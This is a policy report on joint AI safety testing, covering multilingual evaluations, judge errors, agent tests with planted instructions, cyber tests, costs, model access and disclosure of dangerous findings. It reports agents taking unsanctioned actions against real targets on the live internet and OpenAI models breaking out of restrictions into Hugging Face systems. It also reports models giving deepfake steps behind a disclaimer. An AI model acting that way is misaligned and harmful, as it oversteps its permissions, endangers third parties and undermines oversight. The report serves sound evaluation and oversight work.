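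A well-translated prompt can also fail as a test when the law differs between countries. One prompt tested respect for copyright by asking for the text of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the annotator judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which the poem's copyright had expired in 2016.

Both models answered the Telugu deepfake prompt in English. One listed the steps for running the campaign and added a short section on ethics. This was a single run, so the model might have refused on another attempt. Answers in English also make it harder to judge how safe a model is in Telugu, and one model answered in English more than 75% of the time when prompted in Telugu.

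The LLM judge marked the list of steps as acceptable and cited the discussion of ethics. This was the most common type of judging error in the exercise. Models opened with a warning or disclaimer and then helped anyway, and the judge counted the warning in their favor.

Human reviewers can correct the judge, but they also make errors. Only one person annotated the Telugu answers. Canada's Cantonese annotator reviewed an answer in which a model explained how to make fake videos of a public figure and added a warning. The annotator passed it because the guidelines seemed to require that, but found the rule questionable. If a stricter annotator had failed the equivalent Telugu answer, the two languages would have got different scores for the same behaviour. In Korea, four reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw an answer again.

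Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote. This suggests that annotator error didn't cause most of the mismatches, but mistranslated prompts could also have made the answers differ.

### July 2025: agents, fraud and data leaks

The third exercise moved from testing chatbots to testing agents. The members published it at a meeting in Vancouver on 17 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), describes a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, led by Singapore, and a strand on cybersecurity, led by the UK.

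For fraud and leaks, Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Model A was large and closed, and Model B was smaller with open weights. Each agent could use simulated tools, such as an email program or a bank transfer, that had no effect on the real world. The tasks came in three kinds:

- In 93 tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent passed if it refused.
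- In 38 tasks, the request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a planted instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed if the planted instruction had no effect.
- In 25 tasks, the request was harmless but easy to handle unsafely, such as posting messages from a file that also contained a password. The agent passed if it did the job safely or asked for clarification.

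Across the nine languages, Model A passed 46% of the tasks on average and Model B 23%. The institutes' figures for six of the languages were:

| Language | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 24% |
| French | 51% | 35% |
| Kiswahili | 51% | 20% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% |
| Korean | 40% | 20% |

These pass rates are much lower than the acceptability rates in the second exercise, but they don't mean that Model A was safe 46% of the time, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't work the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in that sort of technical failure. Lack of skill could also make an agent look safer. Canada found that Model B fell for fewer planted instructions in Farsi than in English, probably because it was worse at carrying them out. The Canadian team expected models to become less safe in Farsi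 as they got better at the language.

Japan's and Kenya's annotators probably also applied the criteria differently. On the 13 fraud tasks with a planted instruction, Japan's annotators passed Model A on 31% in English, while Kenya's passed it on 100% in Kiswahili. (Japan used its own letters for the models, but its other scores match those for Model A.) Language ability might explain some of this gap, but Model B's pass rate went the other way, from 15% in English to 0% in Kiswahili.

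The report also has smaller inconsistencies. For example, Model A's English pass rate is 57% in Canada's section and 60% in France's. The teams may have differed in how they treated tasks that nobody could mark.

### Why the judges struggled with Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili

Two LLM judges, the large, closed Model C and the smaller, open-weight Model D, marked the agents' work. This time, the main marking sheet did not show their verdicts to the human annotators. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, C disagreed with the annotators on about 23% of tasks on average, and D on about 28%. The rate varied by language, from 15% to 36% for C and from 23% to 41% for D.

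Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili generally had the highest rates. The institutes' own figures show how far Hindi and Kiswahili were from French and Korean:

| Language | C, fraud | C, leaks | D, fraud | D, leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 10% | 20% | 14% | 34% |
| Korean | 9% | 25% | 16% | 28% |
| Hindi | 27% | 25% | 44% | 52% |
| Kiswahili | 30% | 45% | 38% | 45% |

The exact numbers need some caution because the Hindi rates imply that D disagreed with people on about 48% of Hindi tasks overall, but Seah and colleagues give 41% as D's highest rate for any language.

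How well the judge handles the language is probably part of the explanation. Model D's developer claimed support only for English, and D did far worse in Hindi than C did. C's rate in Hindi was close to its average for all languages. If the tasks or the human marking had been the main problem, C should have done badly too.

In Kiswahili, both judges did badly, and their results depended heavily on which agent they were marking. On the fraud tasks, judge D disagreed with Kenya's annotators on 22% of Model A's attempts and 53% of Model B's. Model B often asked for more information instead of refusing or going ahead, and many tasks ended in technical errors such as missing files. It is hard to say whether an agent that started a fraud and then got stuck behaved safely. Kenya attributed 10.4% of the errors in the fraud tasks to language mismatches, mostly replies in English.

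Translation caused some of these problems. Agents need both their tools and their requests translated, and names have to match across the two. In one Hindi task, an agent changed Hindi names into English and failed because the tool required an exact match, while the other agent kept the Hindi names and succeeded. In Telugu, one model matched the task's language only about half the time, so a judge had to follow a mixture of languages as well as a series of tool calls.

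The judges also made mistakes that had little to do with language. They classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. They sometimes passed an agent that had begun a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, while people failed it for having started. In Japan's English-language figures, people passed one model 84% of the time on 25 leak tasks with a planted instruction, while the judge passed it only 28% of the time.

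The ranking of languages also changed between exercises. In early 2025, Japanese had the highest disagreement rate, and Kiswahili wasn't among the six languages above 5%. An institute that wants to use an LLM judge in Kiswahili therefore can't look up how reliable such judges are in that language. It would need Kiswahili speakers to check the particular judge on the particular test.

### Cybersecurity: which settings changed the score

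The UK, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two more open models, E and F, on capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent solves a security puzzle to find hidden text. They used 40 professional-level tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from Intercode. Each agent had ten attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt.

The choice of benchmark affected the results most. In the runs that compared prompts, Model E solved 67.5% of Intercode tasks and 10.5% of Cybench tasks with the standard prompt, while Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%. An institute that used only Intercode would have formed a very different view of both models from one that used only Cybench.

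Changing the prompt had no significant effect overall, whereas in the pilot, different prompting approaches were associated with a gap of more than nine points. But the cybersecurity teams tried only two alternative prompts, and neither involved the kind of tuning the American team did for SQuAD2.0. Removing a tool mattered little because the agents found ways around it. For example, without the tool for running Python, they ran Python from the command line.

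According to the detailed analysis, Model E's results fell as temperature rose, while Model F's barely changed. The summary of key findings and UK AISI's web page swap the two models. The charts and the statistical analysis both point to Model E as the affected model, so the summary is presumably wrong.

Doubling the token budget to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Model E used up its budget in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it was mostly repeating itself without making progress. UK AISI warns that more capable models might make better use of the extra tokens, in which case tests with a low limit would underestimate what they can do.

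Repeated attempts were important. On Intercode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model E did so on 39, so the result of a single attempt would have depended partly on luck for about half the tasks. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts but little between the fifth and tenth. By contrast, the main results on harmful requests, fraud and leaks all came from single runs.

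Testers' mistakes caused some of the failures. A keyword search found signs of a problem with the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed Intercode attempts and 13% of Model E's. One task told the agent to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Other institutes could reproduce such a score exactly by copying the mistake.

### Would another institute get the same answer?

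Only the pilot published different institutes' scores for the same model and benchmark side by side. In the second exercise, Japan and Australia ran their own tests in Japanese and Mandarin to see whether the computing set-up affected the results, but Vij and colleagues don't compare these with Singapore's results. Japan found that jailbreaks succeeded 63.7% of the time against one model, which would mean that about 36% of its answers were acceptable, but the lowest Japanese score in the main results is roughly 50%. The runs may have differed, or the gap may come from comparing automated scores with human ones. In the third exercise, the cybersecurity teams ran a common baseline but published the scores by model and benchmark, not by institute.

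The direct evidence therefore comes from one model and two benchmarks. On GSM8K, the three scores came within two points of each other, which is a good result, but it depended on the institutes debugging their code together. If Singapore had worked alone, it would have had little reason to doubt its 89.9%. A state that followed the same written method without access to another institute's code and logs would be in the same position.

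The evidence on languages is broader but harder to interpret. Korea compared human verdicts on 239 pairs of English and Korean results from the agent tasks. The verdicts differed in 59 pairs, and in 50 of these the agent passed in English and failed in Korean. Such a lopsided result is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the cause could be the model, the translation or the annotators.

Most of the gaps between languages are much smaller. With 156 tasks, a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 points. Model A scored ten points higher in English than in Farsi, but the margin of error for that difference is about 11 points if the two scores are independent, so it could easily be noise. Comparing the results task by task would be more precise. These margins don't include errors in translation or marking, which more tasks would not remove.

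The models are also old. Llama-3.1 405B, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 all date from 2024, and the members chose the unnamed models in the third exercise by mid-2025. Newer models probably answer more often in the language of the prompt and make better judges, so the published rates may make current systems look worse than they are. But mistakes in parsing or file names are just as likely with newer models.

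The members appear to have published no fourth exercise by late November 2026, and so no joint test of the guide they agreed on in July. A useful test would have several institutes follow the guide separately and submit their scores before seeing anyone else's. In the pilot, the members discussed registering their methods in advance, which would be a step towards this.

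## The staff, computing power and model access that testing requires

The Network's July guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers the cheapest kind of test. It still lists cost control among its design principles, and it leaves open whether evaluators may run a lighter version of a test to save computing power. Tests outside the guide generally need more staff, tighter security and deeper access to the model.

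### Five types of test, from the least to the most demanding

| Type of test | People | Computing power | Model access | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | A programmer or two, and people to check a sample of the marking | Very little if a provider runs the model | Ordinary commercial interface | Ordinary office security |
| Agentic test | Engineers who can build tools and read long logs | Often thousands of times more tokens per attempt | Commercial interface, preferably with safeguards off for dangerous tasks | Isolated machines and live monitoring |
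| Simulated network | The same engineers, plus experienced hackers and network specialists | As above, plus many virtual machines | Developer's cyber filters off | As above, with strict limits on internet access |
| Human uplift study | Study designers, supervisors and often hundreds of participants | Little | The version that an attacker could get, or one without safeguards | Vetting of participants and control of what they produce |
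| Chemistry and biology | Scientists, and laboratory staff for practical work | Little | Safeguards off | Secure storage, vetted staff and sometimes a specialised laboratory |

The order is approximate because the tests are demanding in different ways. A simulated network takes the most engineering. If the imitation company from the earlier example has 20 machines, running ten attempts at once takes 200 virtual machines, because an agent changes the machines as it works and each attempt needs a fresh copy. Someone also has to confirm that an attacker can get in by the intended route.

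An uplift study uses few tokens and a lot of people. Suppose 20% of novices can complete a task with an internet search and 40% can complete it with the model's help. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 − 0.2)² ≈ 78

That makes about 160 participants. If the model raised the success rate only to 30%, the study would need about 580. Staff have to recruit and supervise all of them, and a better model may come out before the study ends.

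Chemistry and biology come last because testing them requires specialists and a leak could do damage. Putting 600 questions like DualChem's to a model costs very little, but scientists have to write the questions and judge any open-ended answers. Testing whether the advice works in practice requires a laboratory and a safe substitute for the dangerous material. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that detailed transcripts may reveal hazardous information, such as details about specific pathogens. They suggest that developers give the riskiest reports only to evaluators with strong security.

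### What a test costs in tokens

Model providers charge by the token, so the basic cost of a test is:

cost = items × attempts × tokens per attempt × price per token

At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, running 200 exam questions 5 times each, with 2,000 tokens per attempt, costs $20. Running 50 agentic tasks 10 times each, with 5 million tokens per attempt, costs $25,000.

Agents use so many tokens partly because the model processes the whole history of the run again before choosing each command. If each of n steps adds t tokens, the model processes about t × n(n + 1) / 2 tokens in total. A run of 100 steps at 1,000 tokens each produces a log of 100,000 tokens, but the model processes about 5 million. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples that total. Many providers charge less for input than for output, and even less for input the model has just processed, so a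 single price per token is a simplification.

The cost of testing also depends on the language. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that speakers of languages with little training data pay more for the same useful output. One reason is that the software often splits their text into more tokens. Providers also tend to price in US dollars, so an institute elsewhere may be able to buy less testing when its currency falls.

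The formula covers only the final run, not the tuning before it. Trying twenty prompts once each on the 146 tuning questions from the earlier example would add about $58. Trying twenty set-ups once each on a separate group of 50 agentic tasks would add $50,000, twice the price of the final test. An institute short of money would be tempted to cut tuning first, which might make a dangerous model look safer than it is.

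The Network's July 2025 exercise was on a similar scale. One run would have cost $29,750 per model, at $10 per million tokens, if every attempt at the 119 hacking tasks had used its full token budget. The real cost was probably lower, because some attempts ended early and both models were open, and open models are usually cheaper to run.

Much of that budget went to failed attempts. Model E's results on Cybench imply that roughly 290 of its 400 attempts failed after using up their tokens, mostly on repetition. At the illustrative price, those attempts would cost about $7,000. Software that stops an agent when it keeps repeating itself could save some of this money, but it might also stop an agent that was about to succeed.

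### Budgets and staff

*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) puts the institutes' average budget at $10 million, presumably per year, and their staff at a few dozen people. It cites no source for these figures and counts eleven members of the Network instead of ten, so the numbers are only a rough guide. The average also hides what could be a large gap between the UK's institute and the smallest ones.

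Suppose an institute of this size has 40 staff who cost $150,000 each. Salaries would take $6 million of its $10 million budget. The other $4 million would pay for 160 runs of the $25,000 agentic test, if the institute spent nothing on offices, hardware or study participants. Tokens therefore probably limit an average institute less than staff do, although they could easily limit a much smaller one.

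Building a test can cost far more than running it. In early 2025, the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy invited proposals for work on AI evaluation, expecting typical grants of $200,000 to $5 million over six months to two years. A two-year project at the top of that range would take a quarter of the average institute's budget.

Marking also takes a lot of staff time. The fraud and data-leak tests of July 2025 produced 2,808 logs in nine languages. If a person needed ten minutes for each log, marking them all once would take 468 hours, or about twelve working weeks. It would also require speakers of all nine languages.

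Few people can design such tests. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with the staff and contractors of AI companies. Shared careers and social circles could give evaluators the same blind spots as the people whose work they check. The paper recommends training, certification and independent proficiency tests, which forensic laboratories already use.

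Public-sector pay makes recruitment harder. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits UK AISI with attracting leading technical staff despite paying less than the private sector. An institute without UK AISI's reputation or access to unreleased models would probably find it harder to attract such staff.

### What each level of access can reveal

Even a well-staffed institute can test only what a developer lets it reach. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues distinguish these levels of model access:

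| Access | What evaluators can do | What they can detect |
|---|---|---|
| None before release | Test the public product | Problems that the public may already have met |
| Black-box | Send prompts and read answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning or with filters off | Dangerous answers, some ways past the safeguards and a rough upper limit on ability |
| Grey-box | Also see token probabilities and some internal signals, and retrain the model on their own data | Rare behaviour and abilities that ordinary prompts miss |
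| White-box | Also inspect and alter the model's internal workings in full | Hidden abilities, and internal patterns linked to behaviour such as lying |

Black-box access lets testers see only a model's text, but it can include a version without refusal training and the model's written reasoning, as well as the finished product. If testers have only the finished product and it refuses a question about a toxin, they can't tell whether the model could have answered. The version without refusal training would help them find out, and so would the written reasoning.

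Grey-box access is especially useful for detecting rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer to a certain prompt once in 10,000 attempts. Testers with black-box access would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Testers with grey-box access who can see the probability of every possible next word could find the answer's probability in a single run. This is less useful for long answers, because the model could phrase the same advice in many ways.

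Retraining a model can reveal abilities that its safety training has hidden. This matters most for models that users can retrain, since an attacker could uncover the same abilities. White-box methods let researchers look inside the model for patterns associated with honesty or lying. They might eventually help to detect a model that recognises a test without saying so.

Anyone can have white-box access to a model with downloadable weights, but they have to supply the computers. Llama-3.1 405B, which the Network tested in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, which requires at least eleven processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Storing the weights at lower precision would require fewer processors but might degrade the model being tested.

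Developers have reasons to be cautious about deeper access. Evaluators who can see token probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and structure, and fuller access could in extreme cases help somebody steal it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks, for instance by keeping the model on their own servers and letting evaluators use the tools through an interface. In a Google-supported project, RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, mapped types of access to security risks, and it calls for a common language for access tiers.

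Testers also need time and information. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but UK AISI and the testing company Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is enough to run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but it leaves little time to build a new test, repair one that failed or improve the prompts. Testers also work better if they know what safeguards the model has and what the developer's own tests found.

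The EU may be able to demand more. In April 2026, the Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed draft rules that would give the European Commission access to a model's weights and hosting infrastructure, as well as every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. Few governments outside the EU could back such a demand with a market of similar size.

Some evaluators have begun working inside the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two cases, both in 2026. One person from the testing organisation METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident. They couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material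 that they handed substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

With this kind of access, testers can find out whether a company notices when its own agents misbehave, which they can't learn by sending prompts from outside. Charnock, Williams and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. An institute with a few dozen staff would struggle to do this at several companies at once.

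### AEF-1's conditions for independent evaluation

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testing organisations, has set minimum conditions for independent evaluation in a standard called AEF-1. Adan and colleagues summarise them as follows:

- **Technical access:** evaluators can at least send the model any prompts they choose, and ideally examine its internal workings.
- **Computing power:** they have enough to explore, change the test and run it again.
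- **Time:** they have long enough for a thorough assessment.
- **Analytic autonomy:** they decide what to test, how to test it and how to present the results.
- **Transparency:** they are open about their methods.

These conditions would expose some weak arrangements, such as a contract that lets the developer choose the prompts. But words like "enough" and "thorough" are open to interpretation. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note that AEF-1 doesn't specify when an evaluator needs a particular kind of access, so a developer and an institute could both cite the standard and still disagree about whether a week is enough.

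AEF-1 can show whether an evaluation met its conditions, but Adan and colleagues raise the more basic objection that it assumes the evaluator already has the resources to run one. In the twelve African evaluation projects they examined, teams that designed a test without controlling the infrastructure were at most partly independent, because whoever supplied the computing power or model access could set the terms or withdraw it.

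Adan and colleagues found a similar division of work in the Network's joint exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute moved from marking answers to designing tasks, but the researchers found no record of it running a model. The institute may have been able to run one, but taking part in an international test is weak evidence that an institute could repeat the test alone.

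### Why agents need secure isolation

Testing an AI agent can do more harm than testing a language model that only answers questions, because testers give the agent tools and let it act. In August 2026, UK AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. These actions targeted real people and organisations. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm, but said that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

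UK AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet, so they did not break out of a sealed environment. The connection let them download tools and work in the conditions a human attacker would have. UK AISI had also turned off the developers' cyber filters. Mistakes in the instructions made some tasks appear impossible by permitted means, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

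About 8% of the runs went wrong. Almost all the unsanctioned actions came from one of the seven models, and most were part of a single sustained line of activity. The rate could be very different in other tests, and UK AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

The activity began on 25 July, and UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. Staff then stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. UK AISI had been relying on general security monitoring because nobody had built a system to watch the test as it ran. An institute without a security team might have learned of the problem from the people its agents had targeted.

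UK AISI is now adding finer controls on internet access, along with monitoring that can block an action during a run. Staff will have to justify any internet connection and check that each task has a permitted solution. These measures add engineering work, and tight controls can make a test less realistic, because an agent that can't download common tools may fail for reasons that wouldn't stop a real attacker.

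Restricting an agent's internet access isn't always enough. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that OpenAI's models got around such restrictions during internal testing in 2026 and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. An institute should therefore assume that any single barrier may fail. It could keep test machines separate from its other systems, give agents no real passwords and have someone on duty who can stop the test.

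### How far open tools and cheaper models help

Free tools have made it much easier to start testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and some independent evaluators use UK AISI's Inspect. UK AISI has also released an Engineering Playbook, which it showed to other members in Seoul. France's institute, according to UK AISI's summary, advises starting with lightweight tests and investigating further only if the results give a reason to. A new institute could begin this way without building its own software.

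Cheaper models also reduce the cost of testing. If the price of tokens fell from $10 to $1 per million, the $20 benchmark would cost $2 and the $25,000 agentic test would cost $2,500. But an institute has to test the model it is worried about, which may be the newest and most expensive. More capable models can also work usefully for longer. If the agentic test needed 50 million tokens per attempt instead of 5 million, it would cost $25,000 again even at the lower price.

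Public benchmarks are inexpensive to run because the software is free and the tokens cost little. Checking the results still takes skilled people, especially in languages that LLM judges handle badly.

It is partly right about agentic tests, because an institute can reuse public tasks and standard software, and cheaper tokens would allow more attempts. The remaining costs are mostly in elicitation, reading logs and containing the agents. Containment costs may well rise as models improve, since UK AISI's judgment that open internet access was an acceptable risk applied to earlier models.

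Simulated networks could become cheaper if institutes shared them, but each institute would still need people who could run and secure its copy. Tokens are such a small part of the cost of uplift studies and practical work in chemistry or biology that making them free would barely reduce the total. Institutes would still need the 160 participants and the same laboratory staff and safety equipment.

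Free software and cheap tokens don't give an institute access to a model before its release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that even UK AISI has no legal power to demand this access and relies on the goodwill of developers, whom another government can pressure.

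## Secrecy about dangerous capabilities and test materials

A state that can't test a model itself has to rely on what other testers tell it, and they withhold a lot. Some of this secrecy is sensible, since nobody wants a public set of questions and answers about making nerve agents. But the secret part of a "secret test" could be the questions, the method, the model or the results, and these have quite different effects on whether other countries can use the method.

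### What stays secret and why

| What may be secret | Main reasons | What outsiders can't do |
|---|---|---|
| The method, such as prompts, tools and scoring rules | Ways of drawing out dangerous abilities could help attackers, and developers might train models to suit the scoring | Run a comparable test |
| The questions or simulated environments | Models might train on the answers, and some of the material is dangerous in itself | Rerun the same test |
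| The model and its details | Commercial confidentiality, fear of theft and national security | Check what the testers examined |
| The findings | They could point attackers to a useful model, harm the developer or reveal what a government knows | Act on the warning |

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne list the developer's reasons for secrecy in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025). The weights of a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars to produce. Details of its design are valuable too because, by one estimate, better algorithms have roughly halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months. Training data may include personal information or expose the developer to copyright claims.

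Some reasons for secrecy are less respectable. A developer could submit a cautious version of its model for testing and sell a more useful one, so it may prefer to be vague about which version the testers examined. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version an arbitrary identification number, so that customers could check that they were buying the version that was tested without the developer revealing anything about its design.

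Testers also need to keep their questions secret. This is hard when an institute tests a model through the developer's commercial interface, because the developer receives every question. For this reason, the organisers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set and kept their fully private set off the company's servers.

National security can apply to all four rows of the table. A government may want to hide dangerous details from attackers, hide from rivals how much it knows about a model, or fix its own systems before anyone else learns what the model can do.

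### Canada's case for selective disclosure

Canada's July 2026 paper for the Network covers what evaluators should publish and what they should withhold. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which appears on the website of the country's industry ministry, the starting point is to be as open as possible. Evaluators should always publish at least five things:

- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it is meant to represent
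- what they measured and how
- which model or system they tested, with its settings
- the limits of the results, including statistical uncertainty
- any conflicts of interest, such as a relationship with the developer

Institutes may withhold dangerous test data, techniques for getting past safeguards, and test questions that could end up in training data. ISED calls this selective disclosure. An institute that withholds its data should still explain how it created and checked the data, and perhaps provide harmless invented examples.

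The amount of detail depends on who receives it. The public gets enough to understand the result. "Trusted actors", such as governments, evaluation networks and independent oversight bodies, may get more sensitive material under suitable controls. Developers may need the full details of a weakness to fix it. ISED names the Network's members as suitable recipients of methods for getting past safeguards, but doesn't explain how a government outside the Network would qualify as trusted.

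To detect contamination, ISED recommends keeping part of every benchmark private and comparing a model's scores on the public and private questions. Suppose a model gets 80% on 400 public questions and 65% on 100 private ones of the same difficulty. The margin of error for this 15-point gap is about 10 points, so the model has probably seen some of the public questions or very similar ones. With only 20 private questions, the margin would be about 21 points and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

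A small private set is therefore not much use. Another reason to make the set large is that developers can use published questions as patterns for generating thousands of similar ones to train on. ISED concludes that evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion of the questions to reduce the risk substantially, though evaluators still disagree about how much to withhold. ISED thinks impartial outside bodies, including the Network's members, are well placed to keep the private sets.

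Secrecy about test materials is in tension with the paper's general preference for openness. If the Network's members keep most of the good test questions to themselves, new evaluators in other countries will have to practise on weaker ones.

### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers and Thurnherr's proposal

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI, has a more cautious scheme for tests of biological risk. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* has three levels:

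- **Public:** the research question, general method, main findings and limitations, usually with the name of the model and an example task.
- **Trusted networks:** full threat models, detailed methods, close analysis of the results and some information about elicitation. The recipients might be government agencies, trusted researchers or other developers.
- **Private:** specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test sets. Only those who need the information for a decision would receive it, such as the developer or a national security agency.

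The general rule is to share information more widely only when there is high confidence that it won't help or inspire anyone to do harm. For many items, how widely to share also depends on the test result. If a test shows that a particular model has a weakness that could greatly increase biological risk, the evaluators might leave out the model's name. They could publish more after the developer fixes the weakness, or after a set time such as 12 months.

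Some of the experts think evaluators should disclose more when they claim that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability. The details are less useful to an attacker in that case, and outsiders need them to judge whether the testers tried hard enough. The experts couldn't agree on whether to publish the elicitation methods, so the Forum put them in the middle level.

Neither scheme covers relations between governments in much detail. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), by Lara Thurnherr of King's College London, considers what the British and American institutes would gain or lose by sharing information with the rest of the Network. Sharing would build consensus and trust and help more institutes do useful work, but information could leak, and developers could stop cooperating if an institute passed on their secrets.

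Under Thurnherr's test, the institutes should withhold information for now if it could include a company's secrets, or if a leak could help someone build more capable models or otherwise harm national security. They might still give such information to a close ally. If neither risk applies, they should share the information with the Network. Everything else needs a case-by-case decision.

| Thurnherr's category | Examples |
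|---|---|
| "No Brainers", to share by default | Evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons about running an institute |
| "Gray Area", to decide case by case | Detailed test methods, unfinished research, capability forecasts, and test results shared after a model's release |
| "High Trust", to withhold from the Network | Test results shared before release, access to unreleased models, company secrets, reports of cyberattacks on AI companies |

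An institute that withholds a test result before a model's release could be free to consider sharing it afterward. Before release, the result might help a competitor or a rival state, but that is also when a warning would be most useful to another government.

### Who would learn about a successful simulated attack

Suppose UK AISI tests an unreleased American model on the imitation company network, with the developer's cyber filters off. The model reads the protected file in 6 of 10 attempts. Staff get this result by giving the model unusually good tools and instructions. They also find a prompt that gets the model to carry out the attack with its filters on.

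The three proposals would treat the parts of this finding roughly as follows. The Forum wrote its tiers for biology, so they fit a cyberattack imperfectly. Thurnherr covers only what the Network should receive.

| Part of the finding | Canada | Frontier Model Forum | Thurnherr |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score of 6 out of 10 | Public, with its uncertainty | Usually public, but perhaps only a general risk level | Withhold before release; case by case afterwards |
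| The general method | Public | Public | Share with the Network |
| The tools and instructions | Trusted parties, if they would help attackers | Trusted networks | Case by case |
| The simulated network's files and planted weaknesses | Vetted recipients who need them | Private | Case by case |
| The words that defeat the filters | The developer and trusted institutes | The developer and others responsible for fixing the problem | Withhold, except perhaps from a close ally |

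The developer would learn almost everything under the first two schemes, perhaps apart from the simulated network's files, which UK AISI might want to reuse. Kenya's institute, as a Network member, could receive even the dangerous words under Canada's approach, but it would hear nothing before the release under Thurnherr's. The Canadian institute might learn the result earlier if Britain chose to treat it as a close ally.

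A health ministry outside the Network would get the public version. At best, this would contain a score of 60%, with an uncertainty range of about 31% to 83% because there were only ten attempts, and a paragraph about the simulated network. That might justify bringing forward some security updates, but the ministry could not learn from it whether its hospitals have the weaknesses that the model exploited.

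Telling the developer first and the public later has some precedent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American institute found two previously unknown security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites for its user. The institute worked privately with OpenAI, which later published a general account of what sort of attack had been possible and said that it worked about half the time. But because OpenAI wrote the account, readers had to trust it to describe its own product's weaknesses fairly.

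### US export controls and the classified benchmark

Thurnherr grouped Britain with the United States as countries with privileged access that had to decide how much to share, and warned that this advantage might not last. During 2026, the American government took much closer control of who could use and test the most advanced American models, and Britain ended up asking for access.

On 12 June, Anthropic disabled its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models after an export-control order from the Commerce Department. Two weeks later, the government let the company offer Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, and it lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) quotes public statements by both Anthropic and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, so these events are not in real doubt.

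Lutnick's conditions are slightly less certain because they come from a letter that Reuters saw. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols and releases for future models as well. The newspaper calls the order the first major use of export controls directly on AI models rather than on chips or other hardware.

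UK AISI had tested both models by then. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute was one of "only a handful" of organisations with access before release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an executive order on reviewing frontier models. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government systems, leads a group of agencies. The group must develop a "classified benchmarking process" for cyber abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the final decision belongs to the NSA's director, not to a civilian body such as NIST.

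Developers can choose whether to give the government early access. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes access for up to 30 days before the model goes to trusted partners, whom the government helps to select. The order also rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence. But developers can't opt out of the NSA's assessment, and Breaking Defense (2026) notes that the agency will tell them the outcome only "as appropriate". A company might therefore not know that its model had exceeded the threshold.

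The administration finished the voluntary framework by early August and has kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results or name the participants.

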